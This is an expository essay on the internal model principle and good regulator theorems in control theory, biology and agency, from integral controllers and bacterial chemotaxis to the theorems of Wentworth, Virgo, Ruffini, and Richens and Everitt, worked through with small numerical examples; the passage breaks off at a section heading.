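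In general, a controller that must tolerate arbitrary small changes in a plant with p regulated outputs needs p copies of the generator. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) extends this result to infinite-dimensional systems. Current designs follow it. For example, *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) gives each error signal its own copy of the generator.

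The controller needs fewer copies of the generator if the designer knows which changes to the plant to expect. In *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016) calculate the commands that every possible version of the plant would need at each frequency in the target signal. When the plant has as many inputs as outputs and passes that frequency in every direction, the minimum number of copies is the number of linearly independent commands. If the only possible change is one particular component failure, the plant has two versions, so two copies are enough however many outputs it has. They apply the method to a laboratory process with five water tanks and unknown valve positions. The extra copies are therefore needed because of uncertainty about the plant, and do not represent extra facts about the disturbance.

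### What the controller models and what it leaves out

An integrator models constant disturbances only in a very limited sense. It would compensate equally well for warm equipment, a sunny window or a crowd of visitors, because all of them have the generator w′ = 0 while they last. Baltieri and colleagues quote Wonham's description of the environment in this theory as a "convenient fiction". The controller's copy of the generator also leaves out disturbances that die away by themselves, since a stable system recovers from them without it.

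The theorem does not require a model of the plant. The same integrator works if the room loses heat twice as fast or the cooling is 10 per cent stronger. Someone inspecting the controller could tell that it was suited to constant disturbances, but not how warm the room will be in ten minutes if the cooling is turned off. The controller therefore has no world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, because such a model would have to predict the effect of each action.

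The designer does need some knowledge of the plant to make the loop stable, as Ruffini also notes. In the lab, it is enough to know that cooling lowers the temperature. If someone connected the actuator the wrong way round, one pole would move to about 2.5 and the error would grow exponentially. The minus sign in u = −9p encodes this knowledge, but under the principle it is not part of the internal model.

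*Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) designs controllers for several interacting agents from a finite set of noisy measurements, without knowing the equations of the plants. It still assumes that the generator of the disturbances is known exactly, because the design cannot build the internal model without it, and it calls this assumption standard in the field. Other researchers have developed controllers that adjust to an unknown generator, and have extended the principle to nonlinear systems and to biology.

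### Can regulation by error be perfect?

Conant and Ashby thought that a regulator that reacts to error could not eliminate it, so they ranked this method below reacting to the cause of a disturbance. Their example was a cow, which has a centre in its brain that generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Sensors in the skin let the cow react to the cause instead, so when ice-cold air blows past, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

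The integral controller is a counterexample to Conant and Ashby's claim if one judges success by the steady error. They are right that an error has to come first. When the equipment is switched on, the integrator can only get from 0 to 1/9 by accumulating errors that add up to 1/9. But these errors are needed only at the start. Once the controller has matched the size of a constant disturbance, or the amplitude and phase of a sine wave, the generator's law determines everything that follows. If d instead took a new random value every hour, past errors would carry no information about the next value, and a controller that received only errors could never keep x at zero. Conant and Ashby's claim holds for disturbances that keep changing unpredictably, but they stated it for all disturbances.

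Their ranking of the two methods also depends on an accurate actuator. Reacting to the cause, as u = −d does, is perfect in principle but leaves an error of 0.1 when the actuator is 10 per cent too strong. The cow's temperature in their example does not stay constant either, since a rise is also a deviation. Engineers can combine the methods. If the lab's controller applies u = −d − 9p with the same faulty actuator, the steady error is zero, and the errors before it settles add up to about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the integrator alone.

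## How far does the internal model principle reach beyond linear control?

The linear theorem assumes that the system is already divided into a plant and a controller, and that the error still goes to zero when the plant changes slightly. Neither assumption suits a living cell, which regulates itself without a separate controller. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003), Eduardo Sontag proved a version that needs neither assumption and also covers some nonlinear systems.

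### Adaptation without a separate controller

A system adapts to a class of input signals if its output returns to the same value, taken here to be 0, whichever of these signals it receives. Adaptation alone does not require an internal model, because a system whose output never changes adapts to every signal. In the lab with the controller u = −d, for example, the heat from the equipment never affects the temperature.

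The linear theorem excludes this controller by requiring robustness, while Sontag does so by requiring signal detection. This means that a sudden change in the input must immediately affect the output or one of its derivatives. As Sontag notes, engineers usually want the opposite, since an ideal cruise control would keep every change in the road's slope from affecting the car's speed. But a cell often has to respond to a change before returning to normal.

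Suppose the lab's heat sensor is slow. Its reading m follows the heat d according to m′ = d − m, and the controller cools in proportion to the reading, so u = −m. The temperature then obeys

x′ = −x + d − m.

If the equipment switches on with d = 1, the room warms by up to 0.37 degrees and then returns to its target as the reading catches up. The controller never measures the temperature. It also contains no generator of constants, since m decays to 0 when the sensor receives no heat. However, the quantity z = m − x satisfies

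z′ = (d − m) − (−x + d − m) = x,

so z is a running total of the error, just like the state of an integral controller. Once x has settled at 0, z equals d. There is an internal model here, but it belongs to the controller and the room together, as the difference between a sensor reading and a temperature. The adaptation is also fragile, since a faulty actuator causes the same steady error as with u = −d.

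Sontag's theorem generalises this example. Under its assumptions, one can choose coordinates that split the system into a part that receives the input and a part that receives only the output. When the output stays at 0, the second part can generate every signal in the class. The central step of the proof considers a motion in which the output is exactly 0. All the output's derivatives are then also 0. Since the input affects one of these derivatives, something in the system's state must cancel the input at every moment. The part of the state that does this receives only the output, which is 0, so it has to produce the cancelling signal by itself.

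The theorem also requires signals that keep returning close to their earlier values, which includes constants and sine waves but excludes steadily rising ramps. For nonlinear systems, it adds technical conditions that Sontag describes as "quite strong". If these conditions fail, the split may exist only near one state, or the second part may also need the derivatives of the output.

### Bacterial chemotaxis

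*E. coli* bacteria alternate between straight runs and random tumbles, and they tumble less while the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, is rising. Receptors on the cell's surface control the activity of a kinase, a signalling enzyme that triggers tumbling. More attractant lowers the activity, but if the concentration then stays constant, the activity returns to its old level. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, explain that this precise adaptation relies on the enzymes CheR, which attaches methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB, which removes them.

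A simplified model shows how this can work. Let A be the activity and M the number of methyl groups, which raise the activity. If CheR attaches them at a constant rate k, and CheB removes them at a rate proportional to the activity, then

M′ = k − rA.

When M stops changing, A must equal k/r, whatever the concentration of attractant. M is therefore an integrator of the activity's deviation from k/r. Changing the amount of either enzyme changes k or r, and therefore the resting level, but the activity still returns exactly to the new level.

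Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had already found, in theory and experiment, that the precision of adaptation survives large changes in the proteins' levels and reaction rates. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced this robustness to integral feedback and argued that some form of integral feedback is necessary. In the receptor model that Sontag analyses, the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound, serves as M. He adds that his theorem isn't needed when the equations are known, because one can then find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful when biologists have observed adaptation but don't know the mechanism.

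Bin and colleagues suggest that it could then rule out proposed mechanisms and tell experimenters to look for the components responsible. The slow heat sensor is a reason for caution, because its integrator is not a component. Cells contain a similar arrangement, the incoherent feedforward loop, in which an input u promotes an output y directly and inhibits it through an intermediate substance x:

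x′ = αu − δx, y′ = βu/x − γy.

For a constant input u, x settles at αu/δ, so u/x and the final value of y do not depend on u. The network's diagram has no feedback from y to x, but Bin and colleagues show that the combination αy − β log x changes at the rate βδ − αγy, so it integrates the deviation of y from its resting value. A biologist looking for a molecule whose concentration equals this combination might never find one.

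Synthetic biologists have also built integrators. In the antithetic controller, the cell makes one molecule at a constant rate and another at a rate proportional to the output, and the two bind and inactivate each other. Each binding removes one of each, so the difference between their numbers integrates the error. Researchers have made this controller work in living *E. coli*. In 2018, Robyn Araujo and Lance Liotta published a more general theorem showing that every network, however large, with robust perfect adaptation to a lasting change breaks down into modules of two basic types.

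Real cells may not satisfy the assumptions of these theorems exactly. As *A biomolecular proportional integral controller* (2018) explains, a molecule generally integrates an error only if its rate of removal does not depend on its own concentration. Suppose M also decays slowly, so that M′ = k − rA − 0.01M, with k = 1 and r = 2. The activity then settles at 0.49 if the attractant level requires M = 2 and at 0.45 if it requires M = 10. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a cell. An extension of Sontag's theorem covers near-perfect adaptation, with the weaker conclusion that the system contains an approximate model of its input.

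Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only while the input stays constant, but a swimming bacterium changes its own input. So perfect adaptation does not by itself explain how well the bacterium navigates.

### One variable as a model of constant signals

Many variables can generate constants, including the water level in a sealed tank and the position of a parked car, so we would learn almost nothing about regulators if the theorem required only that. The stronger part of Sontag's conclusion is that only the output drives the variable, and that some function of the variable equals the input once the system has adapted.

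For the bacterium, this means the settled value of M depends on the concentration of attractant, and someone who knew the relation could work out the concentration from M. The equation M′ = 0, which holds on target, adds a prediction that the concentration will stay the same. This information covers only one number in the environment. It does not include where the nutrient comes from or what the concentration will be after the cell swims for another second, so M, like the lab's integrator, is not a world model.

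*Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that disciplines differ significantly in what they mean by "internal model". A neuroscientist may mean a simulation that the brain can run to compare possible movements, and the integrator in a bacterium is not evidence that such simulations are necessary.

### Disturbances in nonlinear systems

In a linear system, a disturbance at one frequency requires a controller that can generate that frequency. Nonlinearity produces additional frequencies. Suppose the equipment in the lab runs through the cycle w = sin t but gives off heat w + 0.4w³. Since sin³ t = (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4, the heat is

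1.3 sin t − 0.1 sin 3t.

A resonator tuned to frequency 1, with the gain of 9 used before, removes the effect of the first term but leaves an error of about 0.09 at frequency 3. A second resonator at frequency 3 removes that error too. A controller built from resonators therefore needs four state variables, although the signal generator has only two.

The extra resonator depends on how the equipment turns its cycle into heat, which the generator alone does not determine. Bin and colleagues therefore describe the general requirement as an internal model of the control signal that keeps the error at zero. In a nonlinear system, this signal depends on the plant as well as the generator. The linear theorem did not require the controller to model the plant, but an exact nonlinear regulator may have to reproduce some of the plant's effects.

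If the required signal is a polynomial in the generator's sine waves, as here, it contains finitely many frequencies, and a linear internal model can produce them. Other nonlinearities create infinitely many frequencies, but a nonlinear internal model with a limited number of variables can still be enough. Marconi, Praly and Isidori showed in 2007 that, for a broad class of plants, 2n + 2 variables suffice if the generator has n. The generator of a sine wave has two variables, so six are enough. Their construction uses a function they proved exists, but engineers generally have to approximate it.

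Controller design is also harder for nonlinear systems, because the stabilising part of the controller has to suit the internal model, and the signals that the internal model must produce can depend on the stabilising part. Control theorists call this the chicken-and-egg dilemma. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021) explains that linear systems avoid it because all the signals in a stable loop eventually have the generator's frequencies, whatever gains the designer chooses. The dilemma also does not arise in nonlinear systems when the generator's signals are constant, since everything in the loop eventually becomes constant. This helps explain why integral control works on so many nonlinear plants.

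The robustness of the linear theory does not carry over. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, prove that for some plants no smooth controller with finitely many variables can keep the steady error at exactly zero under all small continuous changes to the plant. Their example is very simple:

x′ = sin t + u.

A small added disturbance can be any continuous function of the generator's state. Different choices of this function can produce every sufficiently small mixture of a constant and the frequencies 1 to N, which has 2N + 1 independent coefficients. The controller would have to generate a matching signal for every such mixture, but a smooth system with m variables cannot generate a family of signals with more than m independent coefficients. A controller with ten variables, plus the generator's two, has 12 in total, so it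 fails by N = 6, when the mixture has 13 coefficients. Adding variables only raises the N at which the controller fails.

The linear theorem allows only changes that leave the plant linear, so these changes never create new frequencies. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude that engineers who want robustness in a nonlinear setting should aim for approximate regulation, which only requires the steady error to stay below some bound. A controller can also robustly remove chosen frequencies from the error. If the error contained a resonator's own frequency, the resonator would swing more and more widely, so when the system settles into a repeating motion with the right period, the error cannot contain that frequency. The same argument shows that with an integrator, the error averages zero over each period. Other researchers use controllers that estimate the required signal from data while they run,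 or internal models with infinitely many variables.

These limits matter when people apply the principle to brains. Bin and colleagues report that monkeys' eyes follow complicated smooth curves with a lag of 2 to 20 milliseconds, although they take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond to an unpredictable jump. In cats reaching for a moving target, the activity of some cells in the cerebellum stayed changed while the target was hidden for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Bin and colleagues argue that, by the principle, an animal that tracks a trajectory predictively must have a copy of the generator in its nervous system. This claim is too strong, because measured tracking is never exact and nobody has shown that it survives the changes the theorem requires. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because a lag much shorter than the visual system's delay is hard to explain without some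 kind of prediction.

### The abstract version and its assumptions

Wonham and J. S. A. Hepburn worked towards a version of the principle that covers nonlinear systems in general, and Wonham later reduced it to sets and functions. Baltieri and colleagues restate it with four assumptions:

- The system consists of an environment that runs by itself, a plant that the environment and the controller affect, and a controller that receives the plant's state.
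- Regulation succeeds: from every starting state, the system eventually reaches the target set and stays there.
- Once the system has settled on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

A small example satisfies all four. Equipment gives off one unit of heat every other hour. In the current hour, e is the heat and c is the cooling, each 0 or 1, and p is the temperature's deviation from its target. In the next hour, p will be e − c. The controller uses the current p and c to choose c for the next hour. If p = 0, it switches c. If p = 1, there was heat without cooling an hour ago, so heat will come again in the next hour and the controller sets c to 1. If p = −1, it sets c to 0. From any starting state, the temperature settles on target within four hours.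 After that, c alternates by itself in step with e.

With all four assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues recover Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the environment. The model is a homomorphism from the environment to the controller, so it may merge environment states. Wonham rules out merging by adding a condition, detectability, which requires that the controller's behaviour on target be enough to tell those states apart.

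Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate the assumption that there is exactly one system state for each environment state. Suppose the controller also has a status light that cycles through red, green and blue, changing every hour. The cooling works as before, but e = 0 now occurs with all three colours, so no map takes the environment's state to the controller's full state. The theorem about the environment therefore no longer applies, even though the light has nothing to do with regulation.

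Wonham includes this assumption in his definition of internal stability and compares the environment to an orchestra, with the controller and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". The assumption is reasonable for stable linear systems, because the effects of the starting state die away and the generator's state then determines everything else. It is much less plausible for a controller that keeps records, runs a clock or has any other lasting memory unrelated to the disturbance.

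Without this assumption, the other three still imply that the controller models the whole regulated system, including the plant and the controller itself. Baltieri and colleagues consider this theorem the stronger result. The map takes the total state to the controller's part of it, and it preserves the dynamics because the controller runs by itself while the system is on target. The theorem is more general, but it can be nearly empty. If the equipment is off and the room stays on target without help, a controller that consists only of the status light satisfies the three assumptions and counts as a model of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues' definition allows such trivial models, in which the model and the rest of the system do not interact.

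The assumption that the controller runs by itself on target is also restrictive. Baltieri and colleagues point out that if there is noise and the target is a tolerance band, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within the band. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 breaks the assumption even without noise. It can keep the room within that band forever, but each switch depends on the measured temperature.

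### A Bayesian reasoner that ignores its observations

Baltieri and colleagues also connect these models to Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner revises beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations arrive. They reverse the map, assigning to each model state the set of system states it could stand for. Each set serves as a belief about which system states are possible, without giving them probabilities.

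The lamp that switches every minute while a robot circles four rooms illustrates this kind of reasoning. "On" corresponds to the belief that the robot is in the first or third room, and "off", a minute later, to the belief that it is in the second or fourth. If an observation reveals that the robot is in the first room, a good reasoner would conclude that the second room comes next, but the lamp's next state still corresponds to "second or fourth". The attribution stays consistent only because it uses a less precise model of the robot's movements, in which a robot in the first room might go to either the second or the fourth, so the observation doesn't help predict the next room. The beliefs attributed to the lamp also never overlap, whereas an ordinary reasoner could move from "first or third room" to "first or second".

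For a controller, this interpretation applies only after the system has settled at its target. In the example with hourly cooling, the rules for p = 1 and p = −1 use an error to synchronise the controller with the equipment. Only these rules resemble learning from evidence, and they are not part of the model. Wonham acknowledges a similar limit when he writes that the principle represents only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open.

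## Can the good regulator theorem be repaired?

Conant and Ashby gave the regulator the full state of the system and counted any fixed response to that state as a model. Three later theorems keep the idea that regulation requires a model but change the set-up. Wentworth hides part of the state and makes the regulator store information before it receives its task. Virgo and colleagues require very little of the regulator and let an observer attribute beliefs to it. Ruffini measures regulation by how much it simplifies the world's output.

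### Acting on partial information

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility, so outcomes can be good or bad, not just more or less scattered. Instead of the state S, the regulator receives an observation X, such as a camera picture of the bottom switch on the staircase, and chooses an action.

The observation gives a posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state in the light of X. If u(r, s) is the expected utility of action r in state s, then the expected utility of r after observation x is

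Σ P(s | x) u(r, s),

summed over all states. This depends on x only through the posterior. Two pictures with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way. Its action is a function of the posterior, even if the picture is too blurred to settle where the switch is.

Wentworth was not sure whether this also holds for minimum entropy, but it does. Suppose the regulator takes different actions for two pictures with the same posterior. As it shifts probability from one action to the other, the entropy of the outcomes follows a concave curve, so the minimum is at one end, where the regulator takes the same action for both pictures. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the entropy version to partial information and noisy outcomes.

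These results still concern only behaviour and do not require the regulator to calculate a posterior.

### Remembering before the task is known

Wentworth's main theorem adds a delay. The regulator sees X, stores a memory M and loses access to X before it receives a second input Y. In effect, Y selects the task by determining how actions and states lead to outcomes. Y is independent of X and S, so it carries no information about the state.

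Suppose the regulator at the top of the stairs sees one picture before the camera switches off. Later, it receives one of two requests. The first is to keep the lamp dark, which earns 1 point if the regulator succeeds. The second is from an electrician who wants to work on the bottom switch, and the work is safe only if that switch is at 1. Letting the electrician start earns 1 point if the switch is at 1 and nothing otherwise, while sending the electrician away always earns 0.8 points.

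| Picture | Probability that the switch is at 1 | Best top switch setting for a dark lamp | Best answer to the electrician | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch seems to be at 1, good light | 0.9 | 1 | Start | A |
| The same, with a passer-by | 0.9 | 1 | Start | A |
| Switch seems to be at 1, poor light | 0.6 | 1 | Send away | B |
| Switch seems to be at 0, good light | 0.1 | 0 | Send away | C |

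If the lamp were the only possible task, the regulator could store A and B as one memory, since the best setting is the same after both. When the electrician may also come, it does better to keep them apart. Suppose A and B are equally likely. A regulator that merges them can only put the probability that the switch is at 1 at 0.75, so it does best to send the electrician away, for 0.8 points. A regulator that keeps them apart expects 0.9 points after A and 0.8 after B, or 0.85 on average. It has no reason to remember the passer-by for either task.

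The theorem generalises this example. Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for any two observations with different posteriors, the best actions differ on at least one task. Given such a set, consider a regulator that achieves the highest expected utility and stores as little information as possible. Its memories of two observations x and x′ are the same exactly when the posteriors are the same:

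M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

The proof has two halves. If the posteriors differ, some task requires different actions. The regulator chooses its action using only M and Y, so the memories must differ too. If the posteriors are the same, the same actions are best on every task, and storing any difference would waste memory. To keep the proof short, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal strategy, but says that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

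Only the second half uses the penalty on storage. A regulator with unlimited memory could keep the whole picture, which still determines the posterior. So the regulator has to keep the relevant information because its tasks vary, and it has to discard the rest only because storage is penalized.

### What Wentworth's theorem requires

Sufficient richness is hard to satisfy. A picture with a posterior probability of 0.7 would have the same best answers as B on both requests, so the smallest memory would store the two pictures identically. Keeping them apart requires a third request whose best answer changes somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. If a regulator can receive many slightly different pictures, the condition requires a correspondingly large range of tasks.

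The theorem also requires the regulator to be exactly optimal. The regulator that merges A and B scores 0.8 instead of 0.85 when the electrician calls, so the theorem does not apply to it, even though it might be good enough in practice.

Wentworth describes the memory as isomorphic to the posterior, but this only means that each posterior has its own memory state. On the staircase, the memory is one of three letters. It need not contain the number 0.9, and working out that number from the letter A requires knowing which pictures lead to A and how reliable the camera is. Wentworth acknowledges that the encoding can be chosen freely. He called the theorem a side project and was more interested in when a regulator's model matches the system's structure as well as its input-output behaviour.

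A commenter on the post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said one would first have to match the parts of each network to the variables in the theorem. Trained networks also aren't exactly optimal and don't use as little memory as possible, so the theorem supports the commenter's conclusion only by analogy.

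### Beliefs from a set of safe states

Virgo and colleagues use a much weaker standard of regulation. At each time step, the agent's internal state x determines its action. The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state y′ and producing a sensor reading. The agent then moves to a new state x′, which depends on x and the reading.

An observer chooses a set G of acceptable joint states (x, y). G can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G has a nonempty subset R, called a regulating set, that is closed under the dynamics, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

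A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 meets this standard, although it broke one of the assumptions of the abstract internal model principle. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree per step while the heating is on and falls by one degree while it is off. The thermostat reads the new temperature, turns the heating off at 21 or above and on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. G contains all joint states with a temperature of 19, 20 or 21. The system then cycles through

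(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19),

and these four joint states form a regulating set.

The belief attributed to an agent state x is the set of environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

So "on" corresponds to the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" to the belief that it is 20 or 21. When the heating is on, the agent therefore expects 20 or 21 next. A reading of 20 leaves the heating on, and a reading of 21 switches it off. In both cases, the new belief includes the temperature just read. A careful reasoner would know the exact temperature after either reading, but Virgo and colleagues let the agent forget information.

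The beliefs update consistently in every such case. If the agent in state x considers environment state y possible, then (x, y) is in R by definition. Since the dynamics never leave R, the next joint state (x′, y′) is also in R, so y′ belongs to the new belief ψ(x′). Conversely, consistent beliefs define a set that the dynamics never leave.

For the full theorem, let φ(x) be the set of environment states that are acceptable when the agent is in state x, meaning that (x, y) is in G. An agent is a good regulator with sets G and R if and only if

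- the beliefs ψ update consistently,
- ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x, and
- ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x.

An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as an agent that believes its goal is met and acts in a way it believes will keep the goal met at the next step. The theorem requires no assumption about simplicity and, unlike the related theorem of Baltieri and colleagues, covers agents that observe only part of their environment.

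The theorem is so general partly because it is close to a restatement. Each condition on ψ translates a condition on R, so knowing that an agent has a model in this sense adds nothing to knowing that it regulates. The observer also supplies the model's dynamics. The rule that heating adds one degree per step is part of the observer's description of the room, and the thermostat stores only one bit. Virgo and colleagues point out that the environment in the theorem can even be hypothetical. If the same thermostat could keep an aquarium within its range, an observer could interpret it as having a model of the aquarium.

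### The doorstop and the detective

The doorstop can be a good regulator even of a building with complicated dynamics. Its single, unchanging belief is then that the building could be anywhere in R. It is interpreted as reasoning that, since nothing ever leaves R, the building will still be in R at the next step. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial, even if it is complicated, because the beliefs do not depend on anything that changes in the doorstop. They do not think an observer has to take this interpretation seriously.

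Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Each clue changes the detective's internal state, and the set of possible culprits that an observer attributes to that state shrinks. They explain the difference by how far an agent is "intertwined" with its environment, but do not define a measure of this. Because trivial models count as models, they reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer must start by building a model.

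The observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Different regulating sets for the same agent also yield different beliefs. The model therefore depends partly on the observer's choices. Virgo and colleagues do not consider these choices arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the dynamics. They suggest, but have not worked out, some ways to remove the observer, such as studying all possible divisions and goals together, scoring interpretations numerically, or treating an organism's continued existence as its goal.

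The theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time. Virgo and colleagues expect it to extend easily to systems with several possible next states, but not to systems with probabilities. Noise can make the definition of regulation impossible to satisfy. If there is a tiny chance at every step that the room's temperature jumps by five degrees, no set within the 19 to 21 degree range is safe forever. The thermostat then does not count as a good regulator, even if it keeps the room within that range for years at a time.

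### The free energy principle

Some versions of the free energy principle similarly claim that the internal states of living things encode beliefs about the outside world. Karl Friston (2019) and Da Costa and colleagues (2021) use a "synchronisation map" to connect a system's internal states to such beliefs. The map resembles ψ, and it comes from the assumption that the system has settled into a steady state, much as ψ comes from a set that the dynamics never leave.

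Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's argument and find out what it says. They do not know whether the two results are precisely related. Their proof does not use the free energy principle. It doesn't establish the principle either, because the beliefs it describes have no probabilities and nothing in it minimises surprise. An observer can attribute consistent beliefs even to the doorstop, which would be a problem for any reading of the principle on which beliefs alone make a system a mind.

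### Regulation as compression

Ruffini defines regulation using Kolmogorov complexity rather than a target set or a utility function. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps while the world prints an output. Let x be the output with the regulator on, and y the output when a dummy that sends only zeros replaces it. R is a good regulator if

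Δ = K(y) − K(x) > 0,

so that it makes the output easier to describe. Ruffini defines the information that world and regulator share as

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits saved by describing both programs together. The regulator contains a model of the world if this quantity is positive, apart from small error terms.

The theorem concerns someone who sees x and has to guess which programs produced it. Before seeing anything, this person gives each program of length n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ruffini proves that every pair of programs that produces x satisfies

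P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^{M(W:R) − Δ},

where the constant C does not depend on W or R. If Δ is 100 bits and a particular world and regulator share 10 bits, the probability of that pair is at most C · 2⁻⁹⁰.

The proof starts from the probability of a pair, which is roughly 2^{K(x) − K(W, R)}. By the definition of shared information, K(W, R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). The world must also be at least about as complex as its unregulated output y, because running it with the dummy prints y. We can therefore replace K(W) with K(y), and drop K(R) because that term only lowers the probability, which gives the bound.

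Ruffini infers that a regulator which greatly simplifies the output is "very likely to carry non-trivial information about the world it controls". This does not follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, and many improbable pairs can together be probable.

For example, suppose a loudspeaker prints a fixed string of noise unless someone holds down a mute button, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that always holds the button is only a few bits long, so it shares at most a few bits with any world. If the noise is 100 bits long, Δ is usually about 100 and each such world has a probability of at most about C · 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, and the worlds that contain them together keep a fixed share of the probability, however long the noise is. The mute button is therefore a counterexample to Ruffini's further claim that the shared information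 falls k or more bits short of Δ with a probability of at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

Ruffini gives a similar example. The world multiplies its result by the regulator's signal, so a regulator that sends zeros makes the output trivial. He uses this to show that a simple output in a single run does not prove that world and regulator share information, and he offers the probabilistic theorem as the remedy. The theorem does support a comparison between explanations. If two world-regulator pairs produce the same output, and their worlds are equally complex and their regulators are equally complex, the pair whose world and regulator share one more bit of information is about twice as probable.

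Like entropy, compressibility does not measure whether outcomes are good. Also, no program can calculate K for every string, so Ruffini suggests estimating Δ with ordinary compression software. If the unregulated output comes from a short program that imitates randomness, the software will fail to detect the pattern and will overestimate K(y).

The journal version of Ruffini's paper proposes looking for agents by trying different boundaries within a system and choosing the parts that produce the largest Δ. A mute button stuck down would score very well on this test, although it isn't an agent.

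### Where non-trivial models come from

| Theorem | What the regulator must achieve | What follows | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | The highest expected utility on varied tasks, with the smallest memory | The memory separates two observations exactly when their posteriors differ | Any encoding of the posterior |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in the target set forever from some starting conditions | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it | Beliefs that never change |
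| Ruffini | An output that is easier to describe than without it | Any single explanation with little shared information is improbable if Δ is large | Regulators that share almost no information with the world |

Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator only because its definition of a model includes the doorstop's. A particular environment and goal can still rule out trivial models. In the room with the thermostat, the temperature leaves the range from 19 to 21 degrees within three steps if the agent always heats or never heats. It leaves immediately if the agent heats at 21 or doesn't heat at 19. In any good regulator of this room, the belief attached to a heating state must therefore exclude 21, and the belief attached to a non-heating state must exclude 19. The beliefs differ because the agent has to heat at 19 and not at 21.

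A single task usually requires only a few such distinctions. The thermostat can treat 19 and 20 alike while it is heating, and the staircase regulator could treat A and B alike when its only task was to keep the lamp dark. Each new task can add a distinction. Wentworth's theorem covers the limiting case, in which the tasks together require all the information the observation gives about the state.

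The subject of the memory depends on what counts as the state. On the staircase, the memory concerns the position of a switch, which is not a world model. But suppose the delivery robot spends a week trying the three doors and only then receives its errands. Let S be the three unknown opening probabilities, X the record of the week's attempts, and each action a complete plan for an errand. If the errands are varied enough, the smallest sufficient memory records how often each door opened and how often it stuck, but not the order of the attempts. One can estimate the transition probabilities from these counts, so this memory does contain the information for a world model. Errands that have to succeed on the next step would not be varied enough.

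## Must an agent that copes with changed conditions know causes and effects?

Wentworth's regulator has to keep detailed information because its tasks vary. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the task fixed and vary the environment. They conclude that to keep performing well after a distribution shift, an agent must have a causal model of everything that affects its payoff. A distribution shift here is a change in the environment's probabilities caused by an outside intervention.

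### Two buildings with the same records

Suppose an agent has to guess each day whether a lab is humid. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and it cannot see into the lab. Let Y be 1 if the lab is humid and X be 1 if the ventilation fan is running. In the first building, the fan draws in damp air from outside and so makes the lab more humid. In the second building, the fan only stirs the air, but a sensor tends to switch it on when the lab is humid. The two buildings have identical records:

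| | Humid | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Fan running | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fan off | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The lab is humid on 60 per cent of all days, and on 80 per cent of the days when the fan is running.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The arrow runs from X to Y in the first building and from Y to X in the second. A causal model adds to the graph the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For the first building, these are P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.4. For the second, they are P(Y=1) = 0.6, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 2/3 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 1/4. Both models produce the table above, so an agent cannot tell which building such records come from, however many it has.

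The models give different predictions for interventions. If a technician keeps the fan running, X no longer depends on its usual causes, but every other variable still depends on its causes. The probability that the lab is humid, written P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), is then 0.8 in the first building but stays at 0.6 in the second, because the fan there does not affect the humidity.

### Where the agent changes its guess

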